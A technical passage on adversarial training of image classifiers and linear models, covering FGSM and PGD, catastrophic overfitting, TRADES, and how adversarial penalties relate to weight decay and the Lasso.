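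### Worst-case changes and random noise

Adding random noise from the same ball would be much cheaper than searching it. To see what the search adds, take a linear score that gives every pixel value the same weight a > 0. The worst change moves every value by ε in the same direction and shifts the score by aεd. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3 in each coordinate. The coordinates are independent and mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the shift in the score is only aε√(d/3). The ratio of the worst case to one standard deviation is

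aεd / (aε√(d/3)) = √(3d),

which is √9216 = 96 for a CIFAR-10 image. Even a shift a tenth as large as the worst case would be a 9.6-standard-deviation event. If the score depended on only one pixel value, the ratio would be √3, or about 1.7. The worst case is so extreme because thousands of small effects add up in the same direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. They attacked each network with FGSM at a radius of 0.25.

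| Training | Error on FGSM images (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 89.4 |
| Random noise of +ε or −ε in each value | 86.2 |
| Uniform random noise between −ε and ε | 90.4 |
| FGSM images mixed with unmodified images | 17.9 |

Both kinds of noise left the network about as vulnerable as before. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that zero-mean noise has an expected inner product of zero with any fixed vector, so such noise often has no effect or lowers the loss. They describe adversarial training as selecting hard examples from among the noisy inputs.

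The 17.9% error may make the method look better than it is, because the attack was the same one used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the trained network with images made for an undefended one, and the error was 19.6%. If the network had only learned to produce misleading gradients, the error on those images should have been much higher. The comparison doesn't show how well the network would resist PGD, a stronger attack.

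### How well PGD searches the ball

Mądry and colleagues examined the inner maximisation by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, although the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

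This is good evidence that the starting point hardly matters, but weaker evidence that PGD finds the true maximum. All the runs used the same search method, so they could all have missed a narrow peak, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Longer searches also found more errors. Their MNIST network's accuracy fell from 93.2% under 40 steps from one start to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

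Their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 show how much the search used in training matters. All attacks in the table have a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 7 steps (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

These 2017 figures are outdated as measures of performance. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network scored 73.7% under AutoAttack. But later work has repeatedly reproduced the failure of FGSM training.

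### What a poor search teaches the network

The FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of attacked images correctly but only 90.3% of clean ones. The attack was making the images easier to classify instead of raising the loss as intended.

This could not happen with an exact search, because G is never negative. FGSM training replaces G with the loss at the FGSM point minus the loss on the original image, which can be negative. When it is, the term rewards the network for a low loss at one corner of the ball instead of penalising a loss that rises steeply around the image. It does not penalise a high loss elsewhere in the ball, where PGD found an error for every test image.

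FGSM training still lowered clean accuracy by about five points compared with ordinary training, so the attacked images did change what the network learned. A badly solved maximisation therefore imposes a different regulariser from a well-solved one, not just a weaker one.

One mechanism is label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a single pattern per image, so a network can learn to read the label from the pattern. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the restricted set of examples that FGSM produces, and add that at small radii the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same points as PGD. The network can also change its own gradients. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that one-step training can converge to a network whose gradients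 lead to easy adversarial examples, which then have little influence on training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that a network trained with FGSM may resist PGD fairly well for many epochs, then lose all its robustness almost at once, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

They also proposed a simple fix, random-start FGSM, which draws a random point in the ball, takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and clips the result. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

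| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| Random-start FGSM, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random-start FGSM, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random-start FGSM, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

A step of 16/255 equals the width of the ball, so after clipping, every coordinate lands on the edge, wherever it started. With a step of 10/255, three eighths of the coordinates stop short of the edge. Wong and colleagues concluded that training needs examples from the whole ball, including its interior.

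Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained on ten-step PGD perturbations after moving each one to a corner of the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD and zero for FGSM, so training on corners does no harm if they are well chosen. They argue that a random start helps only because it makes the perturbation smaller. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, so a single step better approximates the maximum. With a step of 10/255, random-start FGSM produces a typical perturbation of about 7/255 per value. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, about the same as the 45.6% for random-start FGSM.

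If this account is correct, random starts should only raise the radius at which the problem appears, and that is what happened. Plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the robust accuracy of random-start FGSM was zero. Two-step PGD also collapsed at larger radii.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point in its ball:

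cos(∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η)), with η uniform in the ball.

Gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient has the same direction throughout the ball and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. In a network trained with FGSM at 8/255, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before these changes, the average loss at PGD points had never been more than 5% above the loss at FGSM points, so FGSM had been maximising the loss almost as well as PGD.

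The collapse can also occur in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

GradAlign adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss as a penalty. It penalises changes in the gradient's direction but not its length, so it does not itself flatten the loss. It is meant to keep FGSM accurate, so that training on FGSM examples lowers the loss in the ball. Training with GradAlign did not collapse even at a radius of 32/255, but it took about three times as long as FGSM training because it has to differentiate through gradients.

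In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network that had been trained with FGSM at 8/255 and attacked it using other step lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, even though 2/255 is the smaller change. They call this epsilon overfitting, since the network has lowered its loss at the distance used in training but not at shorter distances. They also found an early warning that takes almost no extra computation. The cosine between the gradient used to produce the attack and the gradient at the attacked image began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their method uses this signal to vary the step length during training.

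Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by about three quarters.

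The two sets of weights give very different functions but fit the FGSM objective almost equally well, so training on it does little to favour one over the other. Pan concludes that after the collapse the attack has no effect and the network is in practice training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy. The five-point loss of clean accuracy in the 2017 table suggests that this explanation is not always complete. Weak tests can also hide the failure, since the network's accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as it collapsed.

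Pan's remedy for collapse is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. This requires a training method whose averaged weights stay robust, and Pan reports that it does not work for plain FGSM training. It prevented every collapse when added to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network, schedule and data. Each result below is the mean of three CIFAR-10 runs with weight averaging at a radius of 8/255.

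| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 | 33 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7 | 43.1 | 32 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 94 |
| PGD | 82.4 | 50.5 | 117 |

Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that was most robust on held-out images. For FGSM, that version came from before the collapse, so its score here is above zero. Random-start FGSM had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs under AutoAttack, while the other three stayed below one point. The best one-step methods in the benchmark reached about 50% in less than half the time PGD took. One step can therefore be enough if something else keeps the loss well behaved inside the ball.

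### Does the collapse depend on the norm?

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, report that one-step training on CIFAR-10 collapsed under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 but not under an L2 limit of 32/255. This is limited evidence that the choice of norm matters, because the steps also differ in length. The L2 limit allows a change of length 0.13, while an FGSM step to a corner of the L-infinity ball has an L2 length of 1.74, nearly 14 times as much. If long steps cause the collapse, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue, a step as short as 0.13 should be safe under any norm.

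Mehouachi and Jabari also tried the norms in between. The one-step attack for an Lp limit of ε is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

At p = 2 the step follows the gradient, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. On CIFAR-10, training was stable at p = 2 and p = 4 but gave little robustness, and it collapsed at p = 32 and above. On CIFAR-100 it already collapsed at p = 16. But with ε fixed at 8/255, raising p also lengthens the step. Its largest possible L2 length is ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 0.03 at p = 2, 0.23 at p = 4 and 1.35 at p = 32. These experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of the norm from the effect of step length.

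Mehouachi and Jabari's own explanation is that the collapse occurs when a few pixels dominate the input gradient. They measure this with a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²,

which ranges from 1, when one coordinate holds the whole gradient, to d, when all are equally large. For g = (2, −3, 6) it is 121/49, or about 2.5 out of 3. The cosine between the gradient and its signs is √(PR₁/d), so a low ratio means that FGSM moves in a very different direction from the gradient. It shifts thousands of pixel values by the full ε even though their gradients are close to zero and their signs may be little more than noise.

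The ratio did fall sharply when training collapsed, but this could be a symptom and not the cause. Mehouachi and Jabari test this more directly with a method that lowers p for images with concentrated gradients. The method avoided the collapse in all their experiments. On ImageNet at a radius of 6/255, it reached 19.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 16.5% for random-start FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. But lowering p also shortens the step, so the length explanation predicts the same result.

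The ImageNet evidence is inconsistent. In a single run at the same radius, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw random-start FGSM collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. The L-infinity ball makes one-step training riskier at the usual radii because its corners are far from the centre. It is an open question whether the ball's shape adds any risk beyond the effect of that distance, and comparing norms at equal L2 length would help to answer it.

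### Mixed losses and TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on the worst points found. Goodfellow and colleagues instead mixed the losses on the original and attacked images:

a · ℓ(x) + (1 − a) · ℓ(x + ε · sign(g)).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trains on a weighted average of the clean and adversarial losses, aℓ(x) + (1 − a)ℓ(x + δ), where δ is the perturbation found by the search. It uses a = 0.5 throughout and does not test other values. If the search were exact, the average would equal ℓ(x) + (1 − a) · G, where G is the maximum loss inside the ball minus the clean loss. Setting a = 0.5 would therefore apply half the penalty of full adversarial training, which has a = 0.

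TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the best-known alternative. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, TRADES adds a term that keeps the network's output probabilities on attacked images close to those on clean ones. Its loss for one image is

ℓ(x) + β · max { KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) : x′ in B(x) },

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

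Like the dropout penalty for logistic regression, the TRADES penalty does not use the correct label. If the network misclassifies an image, the penalty still encourages the same wrong answer throughout the ball, and only the ℓ(x) term encourages the correct one. G counts only increases in the loss, while the TRADES penalty also counts changes that make the network more confident in the correct class.

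The search for TRADES has to start slightly away from the original image. At the original image, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and a sign step would not change the image.

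## Linear classifiers, where the penalty is exact

Adversarial training must find the point in the L-infinity ball around each input that maximises the loss. This is hard for a deep network, but for a linear classifier it takes one line of algebra. The resulting penalty on the weights is exact, so we can compare it with weight decay and work out which classifier training selects.

### The adversarial logistic loss

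A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes the score w·x + b and predicts the class from its sign. The margin, m = y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), is the cross-entropy loss for two classes.

A change δ to the image shifts the margin by y(w·δ). As with FGSM, the signs alone determine the most damaging change, δ = −εy·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the highest loss in the ball is

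log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

The L1 norm appears because it is the dual of L-infinity. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the result for any norm and a broad class of convex losses. An input change of size up to ε can move a linear score in either direction by any amount up to ε times the dual norm of the weights, and a convex loss is highest at one end of that range.

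The formula leaves out the constraint that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Under that constraint, the attack cannot darken a pixel that is already black, so the true penalty is somewhat smaller than the formula gives and varies between images.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this loss in 2014, but their printed version multiplies the penalty by the label:

log(1 + exp(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b))).

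The printed formula is correct for y = +1. For y = −1 the penalty has the wrong sign, so the attack appears to reduce the loss. Suppose an image with y = −1 has a score of −0.5, and ε‖w‖₁ is 0.5. The attack raises its loss from 0.47 to 0.69, but the formula gives 0.31. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) traces the mistake to a missing label in the gradient.

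The penalty can be very large. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. FGSM, which is an exact attack on this model, raised the error rate to 99% at a radius of 0.25.

### How the penalty differs from weight decay

L1 weight decay adds its penalty outside the logarithm:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁.

Its slope with respect to the L1 norm is always λ. In adversarial training, the slope at a fixed margin is

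ε / (1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖₁)),

which is ε times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class on the attacked image. With ε = 0.1 and an L1 norm of 5, the slope is 0.05 at a margin of 0.5 and about 0.0007 at a margin of 5.5. On a badly misclassified image, with a margin of −2, it is 0.092. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe L1 weight decay as the more pessimistic method, because it keeps penalising weights after the margins have become comfortable.

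The penalty's slope fades, but so does the pull of the image itself. Write s for the probability of the wrong class on the attacked image. A gradient step with learning rate η on that image changes the weights by

ηs(yx − ε·sign(w)).

The factor s multiplies both the image term and the penalty term, so their relative strength stays the same however small s becomes. Under L1 weight decay, only the image term shrinks, and the weights stop growing when the two terms balance. Under adversarial training, the weights can grow without limit while the penalty still influences their direction.

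*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) shows that the total penalty is at most ε‖w‖₁ and at least that amount times half the classifier's error rate on clean images. For a classifier with 4% error, the penalty is therefore between 0.02ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₁. The range is wide because the bounds don't depend on the size of the margins.

### When adversarial training is the same as weight decay

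Whether the penalty fades depends on how the radius compares with a critical radius, the largest at which some linear classifier can still be correct throughout the ball around every training example. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the exponential loss, exp(−m), which is close to the logistic loss at large margins.

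Below the critical radius, scaling up the weights of such a classifier brings the adversarial loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite set of weights is optimal. The penalty's slope approaches zero as the weights grow. Above the critical radius, exactly one set of weights minimises the adversarial loss, and it also minimises the ordinary loss plus λ‖w‖₁ for some λ.

The value of λ follows from a short calculation. The attacked loss is exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁) = exp(ε‖w‖₁) · exp(−m), so the penalty is a common factor for all images. Taking the logarithm of the average shows that adversarial training minimises

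log L(w) + ε‖w‖₁,

where L is the average loss on the unmodified images. At the minimum, the derivative of L divided by L balances the derivative of ε‖w‖₁. Multiplying through by L gives the condition for weight decay with λ = εL. A radius of 0.25 therefore corresponds to a weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 if the final clean loss is 0.01.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST and got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied L1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network got stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let it train but had no regularising benefit.

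A maxout network is not linear, so the calculation above is only a possible explanation for why the coefficients differ so much. Goodfellow and colleagues give a further reason. With several classes, an attack can raise the score of class k relative to the correct class y by at most ε‖w_k − w_y‖₁. Usually no single perturbation reaches this limit for every k at once, but weight decay penalises each class's weights as though an attacker could perturb each score separately, so it overestimates the damage. The overestimate is worse for a first layer with hundreds of units. Galloway and colleagues object that the evidence for weight decay's failure is a single training error from one trial, reported without the network's depth or the length of training. The objection is fair, and the experiment does not rule out that L2 decay, or decay on other layers, would have worked.

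### The case for weight decay

Galloway and colleagues prefer weight decay. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number leaves a linear classifier's predictions unchanged, so the size of the weights matters only through the loss. To see what each method does, write the margin as the L1 norm of the weights times D, the L-infinity distance from the image to the decision boundary, counted as negative for a misclassified image. The adversarial loss is then

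log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₁(D − ε))).

Adversarial training moves every image a distance ε towards the wrong side of the boundary, while weight decay shrinks the scale, ‖w‖₁, so that the loss changes more gradually with distance from the boundary. Galloway and colleagues work this out for L2 and note that L1 behaves similarly. They argue that a large ε puts nearly all the data on the wrong side and makes training unstable, whereas strong weight decay only makes the classifier underfit.

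They tested both methods on MNIST 3s and 7s. The first row below is the model of Goodfellow and colleagues.

| Training | Error on clean images (%) | Error under FGSM at 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6 | 99 |
| L2 weight decay, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4 | 59 |
| L2 weight decay, coefficient 3.25, random start | about 4 | 64 |
| L1 weight decay, coefficient 3.25, random start | about 4 | 43 |
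| FGSM training at 0.25 | about 4 | about 29 |

The coefficient of 3.25 is on a different scale from the 0.0025 above. If it were applied directly to the L1 norm, it would keep every weight at zero.

Adversarial training gave the lowest error under FGSM at about the same clean error. Galloway and colleagues reply that resistance to one attack is a poor measure. They set the few pixels with the largest positive and negative weights to 1, which quickly reduced the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to chance. The undefended model withstood this attack but not FGSM, and the model with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both. The FGSM-trained model's weakness is consistent with its L1 penalty, which allows a few large weights as long as the rest are small. The experiment is good evidence that L2 decay protects more evenly against the two attacks in this small problem, but weaker evidence that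 weight decay is better in general.

They also dispute that the penalty fades. In their runs at a radius of 0.25, most images spent much of training in the nearly linear part of the loss, where the adversarial penalty acts like ordinary L1 decay with coefficient ε. The L1 norm fell steadily as the training loss rose. Goodfellow and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that adversarial training worsens existing underfitting. The two accounts apply to different sides of the critical radius, and a model with 29% error under attack is almost certainly above it.

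The penalty also explains why training is unstable at large radii. Suppose the two classes are equally common and all weights are zero. Changing the weight on pixel j lowers the adversarial loss only if the average of yxⱼ has an absolute value above ε. That average is half the difference between the pixel's mean values in the two classes, so its absolute value is at most 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, the best linear classifier therefore gives every pixel zero weight. Galloway and colleagues found that training failed at this radius and left weights that looked like noise.

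They seem to overstate the risk that a strong penalty inside the loss could teach the model to make wrong predictions so that it can shrink its weights faster. Zero weights give an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and any classifier with a negative average margin does worse. Such a classifier could appear during training, but it cannot be the optimum.

### Two points and three directions

Below the critical radius, the weights grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predictions. Feng and Paudice give an example with two training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and a classifier with no bias term.

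Ordinary gradient descent on such data approaches the direction with the largest minimum margin among weight vectors with L2 norm 1. Here that direction points from the origin to the nearest point on the segment joining the two training points. That point is (1/2, 1/4), so the direction is (2, 1).

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1/4, each training point becomes a square with sides of length 1/2. The square around (1/2, 1/4) runs from 1/4 to 3/4 horizontally and from 0 to 1/2 vertically, so its nearest point to the origin is (1/4, 0). The attack has removed the second coordinate entirely, so the best direction is (1, 0).

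An L2 ball of radius 1/4 lowers the margin by ‖w‖₂/4. For weights of length one, this is 1/4 in every direction, so the ranking of directions does not change and (2, 1) remains the best.

| Direction, scaled to L2 length one | Smallest margin, no attack | Smallest margin, L-infinity attack of 1/4 | Smallest margin, L2 attack of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.224 | 0.309 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

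The direction changes gradually with the radius ε. At a radius of 1/8, the nearest corner is (3/8, 1/8), so the direction is (3, 1). It reaches (1, 0) at 1/4 and stays there up to the critical radius of 1/2. In general, for a single training example, the weights point along the vector obtained by moving each coordinate towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. Any pixel whose absolute value is smaller than ε therefore gets no weight.

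### The limit of gradient descent

Li and colleagues proved that L-infinity adversarial training has this effect on any data it can separate robustly. Gradient descent approaches the direction that solves

max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of minᵢ { yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ }.

Equivalently, it minimises a weighted sum of the L2 and L1 norms of the weights, subject to every clean margin being at least 1. The L2 norm comes from gradient descent and the L1 norm from the attack. As the radius approaches its critical value, the sum reduces to the L1 norm alone. L-infinity adversarial training therefore regularises by selecting which classifier is learned, even when its penalty shrinks to zero.

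Their proof requires very small steps. According to Feng and Paudice, the permitted step size shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of pixel values. Feng and Paudice prove the same limit for any constant step size. They also show that after t steps, the distance between the current direction and the limit is at most a constant times ln ln t / ln t.

The two-point example shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. At a radius of 1/4, the attack exactly cancels the first point's effect on the second weight, but the second point still pushes that weight up. The second weight grows like 4 ln ln t and the first like 4 ln t, so their ratio goes to zero like ln ln t / ln t, which is still 0.19 after a million steps. For comparison, the directions (2, 1) and (1, 0) are 0.46 apart. A realistic training run may therefore stop well short of the theorem's limit.

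Li and colleagues show that adversarial training with an L2 ball can speed up convergence without changing the direction the weights converge to, provided the radius is just below the L2 margin of the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary training takes about e²⁰, or 485 million, steps to reach a directional error of 0.05, while adversarial training takes 20² = 400. Adversarial training is faster because the attack keeps the loss from fading until the weights are very large. Using this speed-up requires knowing the margin and the number of steps in advance. Li and colleagues also trained small networks to tell 2s from 9s in MNIST, and the loss on clean training images fell faster with adversarial training, including under an L-infinity limit of 0.1. The advantage shrank as the networks became wider.

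The L1 norm's kink at zero makes the loss harder to minimise. Feng and Paudice prove that the loss can stay high for any given number of steps, using one training example with a single large coordinate and many coordinates smaller than the radius. The small coordinates should get zero weight, but each gradient step overshoots zero, so their weights keep changing sign. Each weight is small, but together they raise the L1 norm enough to cancel the gain from the large coordinate. For a run of T steps, the construction needs 16T⁴ small coordinates, with T above 32, so the example has more than 16 million coordinates, whereas an ImageNet image has about 150,000. Gradient steps do overshoot, but the theorem does not show that the effect would be severe for ordinary images.

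*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) avoids the kink by replacing the norm with an extra variable that must be at least as large as the penalty. After each step, the algorithm restores this condition by shrinking all the weights by the same amount and setting the smallest to exactly zero. Its error is guaranteed to fall in proportion to 1/k after k steps, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on FGSM examples.

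### How the optimiser's norm interacts with the attack's norm

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small L2 norm because its step size is measured in that norm. It is a case of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step size in some norm. Under L2, that step follows the gradient. Under L1, it changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Under L-infinity, it changes every weight by the same amount, in directions set by the gradient's signs. This is the FGSM calculation applied to weights instead of pixels.

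Li and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues on ordinary training with these methods. When the data are separable, steepest descent approaches the direction with the largest margin among weights of equal size, where size is measured in the same norm as the steps. On the two-point example, the three methods give three different classifiers.

| Norm used for the steps | Direction after ordinary training | L-infinity distance from the boundary to the nearest training point |
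|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1, 0) | 0.500 |
| L2 | (2, 1) | 0.417 |
| L-infinity | (1, 1) | 0.375 |

Steps measured in L1 give the most robust classifier against L-infinity attacks, with no adversarial training. Sign steps give the least robust one, even though they use the same norm as the attack. Robustness to L-infinity attacks requires weights with a small L1 norm, because L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity.

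Adversarial training does not necessarily remove the difference. At a radius of 1/4, the loss still falls as either weight increases, so sign steps increase both equally and the direction remains (1, 1). Gradient descent on the same objective converges to the direction (1, 0). Both classifiers are correct throughout both training balls, so either can bring the adversarial loss to zero, and which one training reaches depends on the optimiser. This could matter in practice because Adam without its running averages takes exactly these sign steps. However, an example with two points in a plane can show only that the optimiser and adversarial training interact, not how large the effect is for images.

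### Linear regression and the Lasso

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class, and its loss is the squared error. For coefficients β, let r = y − x·β be the error on one example. An attack within the L-infinity ball can raise the size of this error by ε‖β‖₁, so the worst squared error is

(|r| + ε‖β‖₁)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖β‖₁ + ε²‖β‖₁².

The Lasso, a standard method for regression with many features, minimises the average r² plus a penalty λ‖β‖₁. The middle term above has the same form as this penalty, with λ replaced by 2ε times the average size of the errors.

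Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared L-infinity adversarial training with the Lasso on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements to predict how the disease progressed. As they varied the adversarial radius and the Lasso's λ, the coefficients followed very similar paths. Both methods gave sparse solutions, in which some coefficients are exactly zero. A coefficient is nonzero only if the improvement in fit outweighs the increase in the L1 penalty, so weakly useful features drop out.

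The 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives conditions under which adversarial training and the Lasso have identical solutions for a suitable λ. Every target must be positive, every feature must average zero, and the coefficients must be small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then every residual r is positive, and the average of |r| equals the average target, which does not depend on β. The penalty becomes an increasing function of ‖β‖₁ alone, as in the Lasso. Without these conditions, the solutions are still approximately the same if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero.

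Adversarial training and the Lasso differ at small radii. For a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, and a coefficient β between 0 and 1, adversarial training with radius ε minimises (1 − β + εβ)². The best choice is β = 1, which fits the example perfectly, if ε is below 1, and β = 0 if ε is above 1. The Lasso minimises (1 − β)² + λβ, which gives β = 1 − λ/2, so the coefficient shrinks gradually as λ increases.

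Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the same abrupt change occurs when there are more features than examples, provided that no example's features are a linear combination of the others'. Below a threshold radius, L-infinity adversarial training gives the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm. The Lasso approaches that solution only as λ goes to zero. In the earlier example with features (1, 2) and target 1, ordinary gradient descent from zero found the weights (1/5, 2/5), but L-infinity adversarial training selects (0, 1/2) at any radius below 2.

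The optimiser influences the result much less in regression than in separable classification. Even when the fit is perfect, the adversarial loss is ε²‖β‖₁², so it still penalises the L1 norm and its minimum is at finite weights. Any method that reaches the minimum gives the same answer, unless several solutions tie.

### Choosing the radius

The dependence on |r| gives adversarial training an advantage over the Lasso. Suppose the targets are yᵢ = xᵢ·β\* + ξᵢ, where β\* holds the true coefficients and ξᵢ is noise. Let X be the table of features, with one row for each of the n examples. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if

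ε > 3‖Xᵀξ‖_∞ / ‖ξ‖₁,

then the estimate β̂ satisfies

(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ·β̂ − xᵢ·β\*)² ≤ 8ε‖β\*‖₁ (‖ξ‖₁/n + 10ε‖β\*‖₁).

The vector Xᵀξ contains each feature's inner product with the noise, so the radius must be large enough to outweigh accidental correlations. The bound limits prediction error on the training examples, but it does not guarantee that each coefficient is accurate or that the method finds the right features.

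Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator in the condition, so the required radius stays the same. The corresponding condition for the Lasso is λ > 3‖Xᵀξ‖_∞/n, whose right-hand side doubles with the noise, so choosing λ this way requires an estimate of the noise level, while choosing ε does not. For normally distributed noise and p features of bounded size, a radius proportional to √(log p / n) is enough with high probability, so four times as many examples would halve the radius.

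The square-root Lasso has the same advantage. It minimises the square root of the average squared error plus λ‖β‖₁, so its two terms grow in proportion when the targets and coefficients are rescaled. The 2022 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues describes both methods as protection against changes to the feature table. Adversarial training limits the change to each row (one example), while the square-root Lasso limits the L2 length of the change to each column (one feature across all the examples).

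Ribeiro and colleagues show that, with normally distributed noise and enough examples, a radius that satisfies the condition exceeds the threshold below which adversarial training fits the data exactly. Otherwise the bound would apply to a model that had reproduced all the noise, whose prediction error would not shrink as the bound requires.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a default radius based on this theory by predicting traits of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. Adversarial training explained 35% of the variation (uncertainty range 27% to 46%). The Lasso explained 38% (27% to 41%) with λ chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data to test each value. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the default radius did about as well on this dataset as a tuned Lasso, without being tuned itself.

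## Deep networks, where the penalty is approximate

If the ball is small, a deep network's loss is close to linear inside it, so the calculation for linear classifiers still roughly applies. The input gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights, so adversarial training acts approximately as a penalty on the L1 norm of that gradient.

### The first-order penalty

The FGSM change, ε · sign(g), maximises the linearised loss, where g is again the input gradient of the loss at an image x. To first order, therefore,

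max { ℓ(x′) : x′ in B(x) } ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

The equal mixture of clean and attacked losses that Goodfellow and colleagues used halves the penalty:

½ ℓ(x) + ½ ℓ(x + ε · sign(g)) ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

Suppose an image has three pixel values and g = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1). The L1 norm of g is 0.9. At a radius of 8/255, the worst change is (+8/255, −8/255, +8/255), and it raises the loss by about 0.9 × 8/255, or 0.028. The penalty in the mixed loss is half that, 0.014. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same result for attacks limited by any norm, with the dual norm of g in place of the L1 norm.

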